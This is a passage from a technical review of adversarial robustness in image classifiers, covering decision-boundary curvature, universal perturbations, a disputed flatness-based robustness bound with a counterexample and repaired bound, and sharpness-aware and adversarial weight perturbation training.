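The earliest theory used flatness to explain why random noise is much less harmful than an attack. Only a small part of a random step points towards the boundary. If the boundary is flat and the input has $n$ values, noise must typically be about $\sqrt n$ times as long as the shortest attack to change the prediction, or about 55 times on CIFAR-10. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended this to an attacker who picks the best change within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions, for whom the factor is $\sqrt{n/m}$. They proved that both results still hold approximately for a curved boundary if the curvature is small enough. This condition is strict, because when $m$ is a hundredth of $n$, the radius of curvature must be at least 500 times the distance to the boundary.

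Fawzi and colleagues checked the factor on four image networks, with 1,000 images for each. On average, the attacks in random subspaces had to be 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted length, even when $m$ was a hundredth of $n$. They concluded that real boundaries have little curvature. The shortest distance is an input to the theory, though, so the theory explains the gap between attacks and noise but not why the boundary is close.

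Curvature had a larger role in the explanation of universal perturbations, single changes that alter the predicted class of most images when added to them. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, compared two models of the boundary. In the flat model, a short universal direction exists if the shortest attacks on different images all lie close to one low-dimensional subspace. In deep networks, that subspace typically has more dimensions than there are classes, so the model allows only rather long universal perturbations. In the curved model, the boundaries near most images are positively curved along the same $m$ directions. If the distance to the boundary is 1 and the curvature in that subspace is at least $\kappa$, a universal perturbation exists with a length of roughly

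$$\frac{1}{\kappa\sqrt m} + \frac{1}{\sqrt\kappa}.$$

The bottom row of the table shows this effect, where a sideways step crosses the boundary because the boundary bends around the image. That step would never cross a flat boundary. If the boundary bends in the same direction for most images, the same step works for all of those images.

To test the model, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 100 images to find the shared curved directions of LeNet, a small CIFAR-10 network. They drew random vectors from the subspace spanned by these directions and scaled them to a fifth of the length that ordinary noise would need to fool the network on most images. These vectors fooled it on nearly 85% of new images. Vectors from the subspace spanned by the shortest attacks fooled it less often. The researchers concluded that large curvature, not flatness, causes this vulnerability, and suggested suppressing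 the shared directions during training.

In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) computed the principal curvatures of the decision boundary at the point nearest to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Most were close to zero, and the rest were skewed towards negative values. The published version, *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (2018), reports the same skew on ImageNet. This is compatible with the theory of universal perturbations, which requires only a few shared directions with positive curvature, regardless of the average curvature over all directions.

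Fawzi and colleagues also found that adversarial perturbations are concentrated in the curved directions. A subspace of 200 shared curved directions contained 64% of the length of LeNet's adversarial perturbations, compared with 25% for random noise. The sign of the mean curvature could also be used to detect adversarial images, because it was usually negative near clean images and positive near images that an attack had just pushed across the boundary. The sign reverses because a surface that is convex from one side is concave from the other. Detection became less accurate when the attack pushed the image further.

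#### Curved directions as useful features

A network can be vulnerable along a highly curved direction without the curvature causing the vulnerability. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) kept only the part of each image that lay along the most curved directions. In many cases a small number of these directions per class preserved most of the network's accuracy, while the flattest directions were of little use. The network was evidently most sensitive along the curved directions because it relied on them to tell classes apart. The sign of the curvature made essentially no difference, although the theory of universal perturbations depends on it.

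Jetley and colleagues obtained much the same accuracy pattern from directions found without second derivatives, using DeepFool perturbations, which rely only on gradients. This does not fully contradict the LeNet experiment, in which curved directions produced better universal perturbations than the shortest attacks did, because Jetley and colleagues measured how well the directions preserved correct predictions, while the LeNet experiment measured how well they destroyed them. But the result weakens the inference from the fact that attacks use curved directions to the claim that curvature makes attacks possible.

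The result also implies that suppressing the directions should lower accuracy. Jetley and colleagues shrank ImageNet photographs from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarged them again before classification. Accuracy fell from 57.75% to 48.10%, and existing adversarial perturbations, which had changed the prediction on every image, now did so on 41.65%. When the perturbations were made ten times larger, though still very small, that figure rose to 88.30%.

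### The boundary around individual images

Paiton and colleagues examined many attack directions for each image instead of directions shared across images. They first looked for the shortest change that alters the predicted class, then the shortest such change perpendicular to the first, then the shortest perpendicular to both, and so on, keeping every pixel within its valid range. No practical search can guarantee finding the shortest change, so the distances are upper bounds.

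They ran the search on 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, until they had 50 directions per image. They compared a ResNet-50 and a much larger WideResNet-70-16, each with ordinary training and with adversarial training at an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5. For the curvature measurements, they trained ResNet-50s with a smooth activation function and used 50 of the images, with ten directions each.

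The ordinary network had a boundary close by in many directions:

| Length of change | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
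| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |

The figures are accuracies after a change of the given length along each direction. An attacker limited to the tenth-best direction could still fool the ordinary network on every image with a change of length 0.5. Distances kept rising after the tenth direction, but more and more slowly.

Paiton and colleagues also sampled 100 random directions within each subspace to see whether the boundary was farther away between the directions they had found. In most cases the distance grew smoothly, but for a few images the boundary was much farther away in between. They excluded samples whose boundary point had invalid pixel values. This removed more than half the samples for some subspaces of the ordinary network, so the average may understate the distance.

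Mean curvature was higher at the boundary between an image and its adversarial examples than at the boundary between two unaltered test images. "Higher" seems to refer to magnitude, because the ordinary network's mean curvature tended to be negative. Curvature was also larger within the subspaces the attack found than within random ones, which agrees with the earlier finding that attacks favour curved directions. Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures.

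Adversarial training flattened the boundary more near the images than farther away. The difference between ordinary and adversarial training was much smaller in random subspaces, where the boundary was fairly flat anyway. The distance to the boundary was nearly the same for the two ordinarily trained networks. It was larger for the adversarially trained WideResNet than for the adversarially trained ResNet, but this difference was small compared with the one between training methods. The curvature comparison between architectures is less certain because it used only ten images for the WideResNet. On MNIST, repeating the training from five random starting points hardly changed the distances.

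#### A dispute over the formula

Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier work computed boundary curvature incorrectly. They tested the formulas on spheres, where every principal curvature is the reciprocal of the radius. For a circle of radius 0.1, which has a curvature of 10, the formula in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) had an average error of 5, as it would if it returned the correct curvature and a superfluous zero. The formula's matrix has one row per input, so it has an extra eigenvector, which points across the boundary and has an eigenvalue of zero. With 3,072 inputs, the extra zero has little effect on the average.

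The other formula they tested, from a 2019 thesis by Moosavi-Dezfooli, produced errors of up to 150,000 because it projects onto the boundary with a gradient that has not been scaled to length 1. Fawzi and colleagues give the same projection in their 2017 study. Their measurements are sound if their code scaled the gradient, and Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier values may have been correct. Either way, both sets of measurements show a tendency towards negative curvature.

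### Whether curvature brings the boundary closer

Paiton and colleagues describe their results as a positive correlation between vulnerability and boundary curvature, but they give no coefficient, and their evidence is mainly a contrast between two training methods. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (Sun, 2025) compared more networks. Sun estimated boundary curvature from the predicted class alone, by fitting circles to the boundary during an attack. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary WideResNet had higher curvature than all seven robust ones at every measured distance from the image. Three robust ImageNet networks also had lower curvature than an ordinary one. Among robust networks, however, curvature did not always fall as robustness rose. Of the three trained against $\ell_2$ attacks, the most robust had higher curvature than the second most robust at all five distances.

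The direction of the bend makes a causal interpretation harder. In the earlier table, with the nearest point held fixed, negative curvature makes every other route to the boundary longer. So if the ordinary network's boundary bows away from its images on average, flattening it without moving the nearest point would help an attacker who cannot take the shortest path. But if the rest of the boundary stays where it is, a negative bulge brings the nearest point closer, and flattening the bulge would move it away. Measuring curvature at that point cannot distinguish between these cases. Curvature that is negative on average can also be strongly positive in a few directions, which is all that the explanation of universal perturbations requires.

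Geometry also limits positive curvature at the boundary point nearest an image to at most the reciprocal of the distance between them. Negative curvature has no such limit. For the ordinary ResNet-50, the table of accuracies implies a median distance of slightly more than 0.1, so positive curvature at the nearest point cannot exceed about 10 for a typical image. For the adversarially trained network, the median is between 0.5 and 1, which lowers the limit to between 1 and 2. Moving the boundary away therefore rules out the highest positive curvatures, whatever caused the move.

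Gentler slopes alone would not explain the flattening. If the logit gap $F$ at an image stays the same but its slope falls, the boundary moves away from the image. But the slope is also the denominator of the curvature formula, so curvature falls only if the second derivatives fall by a larger factor. Adversarial training thus appears to make the logits themselves more nearly linear, whereas much of CURE's benefit could have come from smaller loss gradients. This linearity may still be a by-product of the training rather than a cause of robustness. Testing this would require flattening the boundary without training on adversarial examples, while letting its distance from the image change. The nearest equivalent is Srinivas and colleagues' low-curvature network, which was barely more robust than a standard one, but they measured the curvature of the loss rather than of the boundary.

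The distance measurements are stronger evidence against two other theories. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples occupy isolated pockets of input space, and a later proposal attributed them to sharp protrusions of the boundary. Paiton and colleagues reject both because they found that the boundary stays close in 50 perpendicular directions, with distances that grow smoothly, which an isolated pocket or a narrow spike would not produce. Their results support the view that adversarial examples fill large, continuous regions.

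*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) proposes an explanation for why the boundary is so near. Training first pulls the boundary very close to the image manifold, the thin part of input space that natural images occupy, and then adds shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. In this account, the boundary's curvature comes from the dimples. A dimple beneath an image would bend around it, giving positive curvature along the manifold, and a mean over all 3,071 directions could easily hide that.

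## From flat minima in weight space to robustness: the proposed guarantee

Weight-space flatness bears on adversarial examples only if a change of input has the same effect as some change of weights, as it does in a linear layer. Such a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, so raising every input value by 5% gives the same output as raising every weight by 5%. For any other change to a non-zero input, one can find a matrix $A$ such that the change equals $Ax$, and then

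$$W(x+Ax) = (W+WA)\,x.$$

On the left, the attacker alters the input, while on the right, the original input passes through altered weights. If the altered weights hardly raise the loss on that input, the attack hardly raises the loss either.

Nonlinear layers after the linear one do not affect this identity, because they receive the same numbers whether the weights or the input changed. Layers before it limit how the identity can be used, because $x$ is then a list of features computed from the image, and the attacker controls only the pixels. If these earlier layers amplify small changes, a change to the image that is too small to see can change the features greatly. An argument based on flatness in the last layer therefore needs a limit on that amplification.

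The identity also applies to only one input at a time. Flatness usually describes the average loss over a training set under one weight change shared by all images, whereas an attacker chooses a separate change for each image.

### Relative flatness

Different sets of weights can compute the same function but differ in plain flatness. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) multiplied the weights of one ReLU layer by a positive number $\alpha$ and divided those of the next layer by $\alpha$. The two factors cancel, so the network's outputs stay the same. But in the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights, the first layer's block is divided by $\alpha^2$ and the second layer's block is multiplied by $\alpha^2$. If each block has a trace of 1, setting $\alpha = 10$ raises the total trace from 2 to about 100. For a network with one hidden layer,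 Dinh and colleagues proved that such rescaling can push the largest eigenvalue above any chosen number, provided the Hessian is not zero. They studied generalisation, meaning performance on new data, but the objection applies equally to robustness, which depends only on the function.

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, dealt with this by combining the second derivatives with the size of the weights. For a chosen layer, let $w_s$ be the row of weights that feeds output $s$, and let $H_{s,t}$ hold the second derivatives of the average loss with respect to rows $s$ and $t$. Relative flatness is

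$$\sum_{s,t}\langle w_s, w_t\rangle\,\operatorname{Tr}(H_{s,t}).$$

Dividing the layer's weights by $\alpha$ divides the inner products by $\alpha^2$ and multiplies the traces by $\alpha^2$, so the measure stays the same. Across 110 trained versions of a small CIFAR-10 network, it correlated more strongly with the gap between training and test performance than four other measures did, including the plain trace. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) adapts it to convolutional layers.

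Petzka and colleagues also proved a form of robustness. Suppose the average loss is at a minimum, and every image's features move by a fraction $\delta$ of their length, with one random rotation setting the directions for all images. If the correct labels stay the same, the average loss rises by at most $\delta^2/2m$ times the relative flatness, apart from terms of order $\delta^3$, where $m$ is the number of features. The bound can omit a first-order term because the gradient of the average loss is zero at a minimum. But it applies only to the average loss under random directions, so it doesn't cover an attack, which picks the worst direction for one image.

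### The closed form of relative sharpness

Walter and colleagues set out to extend this result to attacks. They first explored the relation by experiment in *The Uncanny Valley* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2024), then turned to a proof based on a simpler measure, relative sharpness, which is the squared norm of the last layer's weights times the trace of the loss Hessian with respect to those weights. The measure comes from *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2019).

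For cross-entropy, the measure has a simple formula. Let $\phi$ be the features that reach the last layer for one image, and $p$ the list of predicted probabilities. Differentiating the loss twice with respect to the last-layer weights gives

$$H = \big(\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)\otimes\phi\phi^\top,$$

where $\otimes$, the Kronecker product, multiplies every entry of the first matrix by the whole of the second. The trace of a Kronecker product is the product of the two traces, so relative sharpness is

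$$\kappa_{\mathrm{Tr}} = \lVert W\rVert^2\,\lVert\phi\rVert^2\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i(1-p_i).$$

Like the input Fisher matrix, relative sharpness contains the factor $\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top$, so it also falls as the network becomes more confident. The trace of this factor is about 0.49 for probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With ten classes, the trace is at most 0.9, and it approaches zero as the network approaches certainty, whether or not its prediction is correct.

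Walter and colleagues justify looking only at the last layer by pointing out that the hidden layers of a ReLU network add no curvature of their own, so if the loss has zero curvature with respect to the logits, the Hessian block for each earlier layer is also zero. They note that this fails for transformers, whose attention layers can introduce curvature. They also state that any Hessian-based sharpness measure is largest in the last layer, but this does not follow, because the weights of earlier layers can magnify the curvature that comes from the loss. In their own plots for a WideResNet under attack, relative sharpness reaches values more than ten times higher in earlier layers than in the last.

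### The claimed robust radius

To get from pixels to features, Walter and colleagues assume that the feature extractor has a Lipschitz constant $L$, so that an image change of length $\delta$ moves the features by at most $L\delta$. They also assume that the features have a length of at least $r$. A changed image $\xi$ then has features

$$\phi(\xi)=\phi(x)+\Delta A\,\phi(x),\qquad \Delta\le\frac{L\delta}{r},$$

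for some rotation or reflection $A$. If $L = 5$, $r = 10$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the features move by at most a quarter of their length. By the linear identity, the loss on $\xi$ equals the loss on $x$ with last-layer weights $W+\Delta WA$.

A Taylor expansion in the weights then bounds the change in loss:

$$|\ell(\xi)-\ell(x)|\;\le\;\Delta\,\lVert W\rVert\,\lVert\nabla_W\ell(x)\rVert+\tfrac12\Delta^2\kappa_{\mathrm{Tr}}+R,$$

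where $R$ is the error of the second-order approximation. The next step drops the first term on the grounds that the weights are at a minimum. With a bound on $R$ and the limit on $\Delta$, this leaves

$$\ell(\xi)-\ell(x)\;\le\;\frac{L^2\delta^2}{2r^2}\,\kappa_{\mathrm{Tr}}+\frac{KmL^6\delta^3}{24r^3}.$$

Setting the right side equal to a tolerance $\epsilon$ and solving for $\delta$ gives the claimed robust radius. Lower sharpness increases this radius, but only up to $\frac{r}{L}\big(\frac{24\epsilon}{KmL^3}\big)^{1/3}$, because the cubic term remains even when $\kappa_{\mathrm{Tr}}$ is zero.

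If the bound were correct, changing an image by less than the radius could not raise the loss by more than $\epsilon$, provided the sharpness had been measured at that image. The bound would guarantee the predicted class only if the total loss also stayed below $\log 2$. Walter and colleagues do not offer it as a tight guarantee. They conclude that flatness implies local but not global robustness, and they repeat this in the version published at ICLR 2026.

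Even if one accepts the omission of the first term, the derivation has two errors. Walter and colleagues swap two coefficients of the cubic equation when solving for $\delta$, and conclude that the radius shrinks with the cube root of sharpness. When the curvature term dominates, their own bound gives $\delta\approx\frac{r}{L}\sqrt{2\epsilon/\kappa_{\mathrm{Tr}}}$, which shrinks with the square root. The cubic term also lacks a factor of $\lVert W\rVert^3$, because the weights move by up to $\Delta\lVert W\rVert$, not $\Delta$.

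### The missing first-order term

Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, showed that dropping the first (linear) term makes the guarantee false. At a minimum of the average loss, the gradients of the individual examples add up to zero, but each one can still be large. If the features are non-zero, the gradient of one example's cross-entropy loss with respect to the last-layer weights is zero only when the correct class has a probability of exactly 1, which no finite weights can produce. So the term that Walter and colleagues omit is present for every image. For small enough changes, it exceeds any quadratic or cubic term, so a bound without it must fail close to the image.

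Opazo's counterexample has three training points, all with the scalar input 1. Two belong to class 1 and the third to class 0. The features are the input itself, so $L = 1$. The average loss is lowest when class 1 has probability 2/3, which the weights $W=(0,\log 2)$ achieve. As the logit of class 1 increases from $\log 2$, the loss on each class-1 point falls at rate 1/3 and the loss on the class-0 point rises at rate 2/3. The three rates sum to zero, although none is zero.

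Moving one of the class-1 points from 1 to 0.99 raises its loss from 0.4055 to 0.4078, an increase of 0.00232. Relative sharpness at this point is $(\log 2)^2\times 1\times\frac49$, or about 0.21, and the published bound, with $r = 0.99$, allows an increase of 0.000011. The true increase is more than 210 times as large. Restoring the first term to the inequality adds about 0.0033 to the bound, which then exceeds the true increase.

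The radius fails in the same way. For a tolerance of 0.0001, the published bound certifies every change up to 0.0299. The change of 0.01 is well inside that radius, yet it raises the loss by 23 times the tolerance. The example therefore refutes the promised limit on the loss, but it does not produce a misclassification, because the predicted class changes only at an input of 0.

Identical inputs with conflicting labels are less contrived than they may look, because the average cross-entropy has a minimum at finite weights only if the classes overlap somewhat in feature space. If the last layer could separate them perfectly, scaling up its weights would always lower the loss further.

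### Trained networks and a repaired bound

Opazo then measured how much the omitted term matters, using five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and the same 2,048 test images for each. For every image, Opazo moved the last-layer features in the direction that raises the loss fastest and compared the actual rise in loss with the curvature term, $\tfrac12\Delta^2\kappa_{\mathrm{Tr}}$.

| Step, as a share of feature length | Cases where the loss rose more than the curvature term | First-order term divided by curvature term (median) | Repaired bound divided by actual rise (median) |
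|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 100% | 1,060 | 1.04 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 106 | 1.39 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 10.6 | 4.91 |
| 0.003 | 100% | 3.53 | 12.6 |
| 0.01 | 98.34% | 1.06 | 38.0 |

The two terms become equal in size only when the features move by about 1% of their length. With a loss tolerance of 0.1, a radius based on the curvature term alone let the loss rise past the tolerance in 24.43% of cases. The comparison leaves out the cubic term of the published bound, so it measures how much the missing slope matters but does not test the full inequality. It also moves the features directly, and some of those moves may be impossible to produce with a small change to the image.

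The last column refers to a bound that Opazo proposes as a replacement. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, and let $D$ be the largest distance between any two rows of the last-layer weight matrix. For every feature change $d$,

$$\ell(\phi+d)-\ell(\phi)\;\le\;\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert+\frac{D^2}{8}\lVert d\rVert^2.$$

The curvature of the loss along a direction $u$ of length 1 is the variance of the numbers $u^\top w_i$ under the predicted probabilities. A variance is at most a quarter of the squared range, and the range here is at most $D$, so the curvature never exceeds $D^2/4$ anywhere in feature space. Solving for the distance at which the bound reaches $\epsilon$ gives a safe radius of

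$$\frac{2\epsilon}{\lVert g\rVert+\sqrt{\lVert g\rVert^2+D^2\epsilon/2}}.$$

The bound requires a linear last layer with softmax and cross-entropy, but the weights do not have to be at a minimum of the loss, and the features do not need a minimum length. Dividing the radius by $L$, a proven Lipschitz constant for the feature extractor, converts it into a radius for the image. For a deep network, it is difficult to prove a constant small enough to give a useful radius.

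In the three-point example, the repaired radius for a tolerance of 0.0001 is 0.00043, about a seventieth of the published one. The same formula can also give a radius within which the prediction does not change. Setting $\epsilon$ to 0.288, the amount by which the loss can rise before it reaches $\log 2$, gives a radius of 0.99, just under the true distance to the decision boundary, which is 1.

The formula is the same lower bound as that of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, with $\epsilon$ as the loss margin and $D^2/4$ as the curvature. Their version was an approximation because it assumed constant curvature, whereas $D^2/4$ is an upper bound on the curvature everywhere, so the result is a guarantee. But this upper bound depends only on the weights. The factor $\sum p_i(1-p_i)$, which makes the loss look flat around a confident prediction, no longer appears in the curvature term, and confidence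 enters only through the slope. The repaired certificate is therefore no longer based on the flatness of a minimum. It is loose at larger steps because it assumes the worst possible probabilities along the way.

### A measure that changes while the network stays the same

Relative sharpness also has a version of the fault that Dinh and colleagues identified. The weight norm corrects for rescaling of whole layers, but softmax classifiers have another symmetry. Adding the same vector $v$ to every row of the last-layer weights raises all the logits by $v^\top\phi$, which leaves every probability unchanged, but the weight norm grows without limit as $v$ gets longer. In the three-point example, adding 10 to both weights raises relative sharpness from 0.21 to 95 without changing the network's predictions.

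This fault does not invalidate a certificate. Relative sharpness is still an upper bound on the relative flatness of Petzka and colleagues after the shift, so an inflated value only gives a smaller radius. But the radius then depends on an arbitrary choice of weights, so it does not measure the network's robustness. The shift does not change the original relative flatness, so the problem comes from simplifying it to relative sharpness.

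Opazo removes it by subtracting the average row from every row, which gives the smallest value that any such shift can produce. In ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNets, the uncorrected measure started only 10% to 12% above the centred one, and the standard penalty on large weights brought the two together during training. However, a common convention that sets one class's weights to zero doubles the measure on average. Centring also does not make the measure tight. On small transformers trained on modular addition, the centred value was still more than 100 times the exact relative flatness.

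The dependence on $v$ matters more when the measure is a training target. Opazo took 45 pairs of networks with practically identical outputs, where one network in each pair had a shift that made its relative sharpness 100 times larger. Both networks then received the same single training step with the measure included in the objective. In each of the five pairs of fully trained ResNets, the largest difference between the two networks' predicted probabilities after this step was at least 0.99. With the centred measure, the two networks in each pair still made nearly the same predictions. Shifts this large do not arise in ordinary training, but the result complicates any causal test of relative sharpness, because the same intervention can have different effects on two networks that compute the same function.

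Walter and colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly to Opazo's criticisms.

### What remains of the link

*On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (Ma and Ying, 2021) considers a network with a single output $f(x)$, trained with squared loss, that fits every training example exactly. In this setting the first-order term does vanish for every example, because the gradient of the squared loss is the error multiplied by the gradient of the output, and every error is zero. The trace of the weight Hessian then equals the average of $\lVert\nabla_W f(x_i)\rVert^2$ over the $n$ training examples.

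Ma and Ying also apply the linear identity to the first layer instead of the last, so they need no Lipschitz constant. If $W_1$ is the first layer's weight matrix, the chain rule gives

$$\lVert\nabla_x f\rVert\le\frac{\lVert W_1\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert}\,\lVert\nabla_{W_1}f\rVert,$$

and averaging the squares over the training data gives

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\lVert\nabla_x f(x_i)\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{\lVert W_1\rVert^2}{\min_i\lVert x_i\rVert^2}\,\operatorname{Tr}(H).$$

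A flat minimum therefore limits how steeply the output changes with the input, provided the first-layer weights are not too large and no input is close to zero. Ma and Ying compared the gradients with respect to the weights and the input in a fully connected network trained on images of clothing and in a VGG-11 trained on CIFAR-10. They found that the two were strongly correlated across solutions reached with different learning rates and batch sizes. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) uses the same inequality and extends the approach to all linear layers, which keeps the bounds more stable as the weights change during training.

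Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, restates the result so that it no longer depends on the choice among equivalent sets of weights. The proof treats all weights connected by a symmetry as a single point and measures flatness in the resulting space. It still requires squared loss and an exact fit, and it also assumes that gradients in this space control the first-layer gradients. Miyagawa also proves that if small deviations from the minimum do not grow, on average, under a step of stochastic gradient descent, this measure of flatness is at most $2B/\eta$, where $B$ is the batch size and $\eta$ the learning rate. In a test on a ten-neuron network with 25 training examples, all 11 stable combinations of batch size and learning rate satisfied this limit.

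These results are sounder than the proposed certificate, but they guarantee much less. Image classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, which no finite weights can fit exactly. The bound also controls the slope only at the training images, while the distance to the decision boundary depends on the margin and on how the slope changes between the image and the boundary. Finally, the bound applies only to an average. With 50,000 training images, an average squared gradient norm of 2 could mean a gradient norm of 316 at one image and zero at all the others.

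## Robustness of models trained for flat minima

Training a network towards a flat minimum might make it more robust in practice, even though the proposed guarantee fails. The best-known method for finding flat minima is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020 to improve accuracy on ordinary test images.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

SAM minimises the highest loss within a small distance of the current weights:

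$$\min_{w}\;\max_{\lVert v\rVert\le\rho} L(w+v).$$

Here $L$ is the average loss on a batch of unaltered images, $v$ is a change to the weights and $\rho$ is the maximum length of $v$. The problem has the same form as adversarial training, but the worst-case change applies to the weights, and all images in the batch share it.

Each SAM training step first computes the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the weights $w$ and moves the weights to $w+\rho g/\lVert g\rVert$, where the loss is usually higher. It then computes a second gradient there and uses it to update the original weights, so each step needs two backward passes instead of one. At a minimum whose largest curvature is $\lambda$, the inner maximisation adds about $\tfrac12\lambda\rho^2$ to the loss. With $\rho = 0.1$, this increase is 0.5 for a curvature of 100 and 0.005 for a curvature of 1, so SAM favours the flatter minimum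 even if its ordinary loss is somewhat higher.

Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, compared SAM with standard and adversarial training on CIFAR-100. The last three columns give robust accuracy:

| Training | Clean accuracy | $\ell_\infty$, 1/255 | $\ell_\infty$, 2/255 | $\ell_2$, 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.9% | 13.6% | 1.7% | 21.2% |
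| SAM, $\rho = 0.4$ | 78.7% | 28.3% | 6.5% | 36.2% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ limit 16/255 | 74.8% | 52.8% | 31.4% | 57.7% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ limit 8/255 | 60.4% | 55.1% | 50.4% | 54.3% |

SAM improved both clean and robust accuracy, but the tests used very small perturbation limits. The $\ell_2$ limit of 32/255 is a quarter of the usual one, and the $\ell_\infty$ limits of 1/255 and 2/255 are an eighth and a quarter of the usual 8/255. Doubling the $\ell_\infty$ limit reduced SAM's advantage in robust accuracy over standard training from 14.7 points to 4.8. An attacker allowed 8/255 can also use any change within 2/255, so the SAM network's robust accuracy at the usual limit cannot exceed the 6.5% measured at 2/255.

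Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*. At an $\ell_2$ limit of 32/255 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 31.7% with standard training to 51.8% with SAM, while clean accuracy stayed at about 94.5%. They tested with AutoAttack, so weak attacks are unlikely to explain the gain. Adversarial training with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 reached 79.5% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was ten points lower. On CIFAR-100, they emphasise a rise from 3.4% to 25.4%, but the 3.4% comes from a network trained with a different optimiser, Adam. Compared with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which reached 11.4%, the gain is 14 points instead of 22.

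The gain also depended on the architecture. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, SAM added 11.9 points for a ResNet-18, 2.4 for a WideResNet and 2.9 for a vision transformer.

Both papers recommend SAM as a lightweight substitute for adversarial training when clean accuracy matters most. This is reasonable for very small changes to the input, but mild adversarial training is a strong alternative. In the CIFAR-100 table above, adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ limit of 16/255 had clean accuracy 2.1 points lower than standard training. Its robust accuracy at twice that limit was 57.7%, compared with 36.2% for SAM.

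#### A toy model of the effect

Both papers explain SAM's benefit with a linear classifier for two classes. One feature is always 1 or −1 and matches the label with probability $p$. A small attack cannot change its sign. The other $n$ features are noisy, with variance 1 and a mean of only $\eta$ in the direction of the correct label, so an attack can easily shift them. Let $W$ be the weight on the first feature divided by the total weight on the others. Standard training gives

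$$W^* = \frac{\ln p-\ln(1-p)}{2n\eta}.$$

Adversarial training with a perturbation limit of $\varepsilon$ multiplies the relative weight on the robust feature by $\eta/(\eta-\varepsilon)$, so setting $\varepsilon=\eta/2$ doubles it. For SAM, the papers' estimate of this factor is $1+\tfrac23\rho^2$, with the noisy features' weights fixed at 1.

The published formula gets the direction of this effect right but overstates its size. Zhang, He and colleagues drop a factor of $1/(2n)$ from an exponent in their proof, and restoring it gives $1+\rho^2/(3n)$. For one noisy feature with $\eta = 1$, $p = 0.88$ and $\rho = 0.5$, a direct calculation gives an increase of about 8.5%, compared with 8.3% from the corrected formula and 16.7% from the published one. With 100 noisy features and the same $\rho$, the corrected increase is less than 0.1%. The toy model therefore gives little reason to expect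 the large gains seen in the experiments.

### Flatness of the adversarial loss

SAM flattens the ordinary loss, which is the average loss over unaltered images. The adversarial loss, the average after an attack has perturbed each image, can also be flat or sharp, depending on how much it rises when the weights change. A network can have a flat ordinary loss and still have a high adversarial loss, so flattening the ordinary loss does not guarantee robustness.

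Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, studied the adversarial loss to understand robust overfitting. After 200 epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 84% on training images but 43% on test images. They moved the weights in random directions and plotted how fast the adversarial loss rose, generating new adversarial examples at every point. Earlier studies had reused examples made for the original weights, which underestimates the loss because those examples are less effective against the altered network. The loss was flat around the current weights until test robustness peaked at epoch 103, then became sharper as the gap between training and test robustness widened.

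Their method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), adds a SAM-like step to adversarial training:

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{v}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ell(w+v,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i), \qquad \lVert v_l\rVert\le\gamma\lVert w_l\rVert.$$

Each image has its own change $\delta_i$, but the whole batch shares the weight change $v$. The limit on $v$ is proportional to the size of the weights in each layer $l$, which avoids the rescaling problem that Dinh and colleagues identified. Ten PGD steps produce the adversarial images, and one gradient step then moves the weights to raise the loss on them. The optimiser computes the training gradient at these altered weights, removes $v$ and applies the update. This adds about 8% to the training time.

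AWP's gains, unlike SAM's, have been shown at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. Against AutoAttack at this limit, AWP raised the robust accuracy of five kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 by between 0.5 and 3.1 points. Accuracy rose from 52.60% to 54.04% for standard adversarial training and from 53.08% to 56.17% for TRADES. But these networks also train on adversarial images, so AWP adds to robustness that adversarial training already provides.

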